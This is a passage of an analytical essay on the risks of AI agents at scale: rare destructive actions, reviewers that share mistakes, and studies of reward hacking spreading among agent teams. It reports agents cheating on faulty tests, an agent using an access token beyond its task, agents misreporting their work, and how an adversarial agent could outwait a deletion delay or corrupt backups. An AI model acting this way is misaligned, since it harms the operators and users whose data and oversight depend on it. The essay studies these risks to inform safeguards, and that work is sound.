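| Tasks | Expected destructive actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost certain |

A developer who tested this agent on 10,000 tasks would almost certainly see no destructive actions. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million tasks in a row without one.

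It may be possible to find out with fewer tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each request is to produce a particular bad behavior, even when the chance is tiny. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as they sample more requests, so they can extrapolate from it. Their forecasts of behaviors such as power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemistry worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they tested. The method relies on some requests being much riskier than others, whereas I assumed a constant rate of one in ten million. Real accidents probably cluster in bad circumstances, such as when a job is failing on a computer where a powerful access token is available.

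Most actions an AI agent takes can't do much damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, about 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These are rough judgments that Claude made from limited information. At the same rate, a billion tool calls would include eight million irreversible ones. Nearly all of those might be as harmless as an email to a customer, but the overall rate is little help in judging how much harm the others could do.

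### Checkers that make the same mistake

The usual protection against rare errors is to have something else check the work. If an agent proposes a dangerous command once in 1,000 jobs, and a reviewing agent misses one dangerous command in 100, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 jobs, provided their errors are independent. A second reviewer of the same quality, also independent, reduces this to once in ten million.

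Suppose that a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a mistake all three agents make, such as treating a certain folder as if it held only temporary files. Both reviewers will approve all of those commands. The system will then fail about once in 10,000 jobs, 1,000 times as often as before, and adding more reviewers of the same kind will hardly help. This is a real danger if the reviewers are copies of the same model, for the same reason that voting among copies doesn't remove repeated errors. Railway's 48-hour delay avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on any model correctly identifying what is in the folder.

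Copies of an agent can also make the same error at the same time. Data recovery specialists could handle 100 independent deletions spread over a year, or about two a week. If one software update triggered the same mistake in every copy, all 100 might happen in an afternoon, and some might hit the companies that the other victims rely on to recover.

In November 2026, a run of outages locked Americans out of their bank accounts, stopped them boarding flights and cut off their email. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that technical teams were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and that some of the fixes caused failures. Rushed fixes like these can cause trouble at many organizations at about the same time without any human or AI intending it. The outages are not a clear case of a shared failure, however. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke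 all at once*, considers them probably unconnected, though the weaknesses behind them may be connected.

### How cheating spreads through a group

Agents can also pick up a mistake from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

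Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the programs teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labeled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw a cheating program labeled "accepted" in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the opening round, 33% of the agents in teams cheated, even though the file was still empty and gave them no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty file cheated.

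A reviewer didn't stop the cheating from spreading either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected programs stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated too.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors. This time there were no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

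The effect isn't universal. On the other problem used in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, so we don't know how far the result applies to other work.

Still, the experiments suggest that a group can do consistent harm when none of its members has a lasting harmful goal. Each agent was apparently just trying to get its own program accepted. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The tendency therefore mostly ended with the conversation, but the shared file remained for the next agent to read.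 Similarly, new employees in an office where a fire door is always propped open can learn to prop it open without anyone wanting a fire.

The 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently just to cheat on their tasks, are a more serious example.

This kind of group should be easier to correct than a group of conspirators, because someone can repair the test or clean up the file. But warnings work better before the system has accepted a cheat. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread. Developers who test each agent alone may miss the problem, since they would see the 7% and not the 94%.

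### Accidents and adversaries

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to commands sent by software, so if an agent deletes a database by mistake, someone has time to undo it. An agent that wanted the data gone could find out about the delay and delete the database at the start of a long weekend, when the delay might run out before anyone noticed. It could also corrupt the records gradually until every backup was corrupt too.

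Accidents happen at some rate whether or not anyone is watching, so a company can learn a lot about them from its logs. A year of clean logs is much weaker evidence of safety if an agent might have a hidden goal, because it could behave perfectly all year while waiting for better access. Accidents can also be hard to spot, since agents often give misleading reports of their own work, but they aren't timed to avoid scrutiny.

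Fixes also last longer against accidents than against an adversary. Once a company corrects the flaw that let an agent accidentally delete its database, accidents of that kind stop. An adversary looks for another flaw, so the company has to find them all.

The worst plausible outcome is also usually worse with an adversary. A mistaken command does its damage and stops, so it causes a lasting loss only if the backup is also broken and nobody notices in time. If each of these failures has an independent chance of one in 100, only one mistaken command in 10,000 will meet both. An adversary would try to make them happen together, but failures can also happen together by accident when they share a cause. The command that deleted PocketOS's database also made its backups appear unavailable, because Railway's older system deleted everything attached to the database at once.

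The PocketOS agent falls between the two sides of this comparison. Its goal was to finish a task, not to cause harm, but its action was more than a simple slip, because it found a token that let it do more than the task required. The claim that accidents don't adapt is therefore true of a misread date or a mistyped folder name, but less true of persistent agents, which may work around one barrier after another to finish a task. But such an agent would normally stop once the task was done, whereas an agent whose goal was the harm itself would keep going.

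### How bad could an accident be?

The accidents so far support the view that such failures will stay limited and correctable. Lemkin and PocketOS got their data back, and the television editors still had their footage. The companies involved lost money or reputation, so they had good reasons to prevent a repeat. Replit began automatically separating its customers' test databases from their live ones, and Railway's delay now protects all its customers. Frequent small accidents can also expose a weakness before anyone trusts agents with something more important. People also still seem to be monitoring their agents. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

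The best argument on the other side is that these accidents stayed small because someone had kept a copy. Restoring a copy can't undo a wrong dose of medicine or a chemical leak. Some of the riskiest actions in Anthropic's sample involved moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory, although Anthropic couldn't tell which actions were real or simulated. Half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where copies are easy to make and undoing a change is routine, but agents are spreading into fields where neither is true.

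Oversight is also loosening in some ways. New users let Anthropic's coding agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. On the company's wider platform, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex. These figures are from early 2026, when agents could do much less than they can now.

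Learning from accidents also requires that the early ones be survivable. When errors are independent, everyone else can learn from the first deleted database. This is harder when systems share an error that stays hidden until some unusual event triggers it everywhere. If the same model ordered drugs for most of a country's hospitals, and an update led every copy to misread the same unit, there might be no small accident to learn from first.

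Müller and Cannon reject the usual argument for existential risk from AI but concede much of this. They write that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage "if designed or used badly", and that this is perhaps a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large and lasting damage that might stop short of human extinction. They add that such damage wouldn't be due to superintelligence. Their concession holds whether or not an intelligent system would question its goals, because the hospital agents could do their damage without a goal worth questioning.

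I think the first argument is more accurate about today's agents, but the second is a stronger warning about what people might connect agents to. Under either argument, agents without a harmful goal still need backups, delays and narrow permissions, which were the main reason these accidents stayed small. The lack of such a goal does make the worst outcomes less likely. If the hospital agents began ordering the wrong doses, they would have no plan to stop pharmacists from switching them off and ordering by telephone again.
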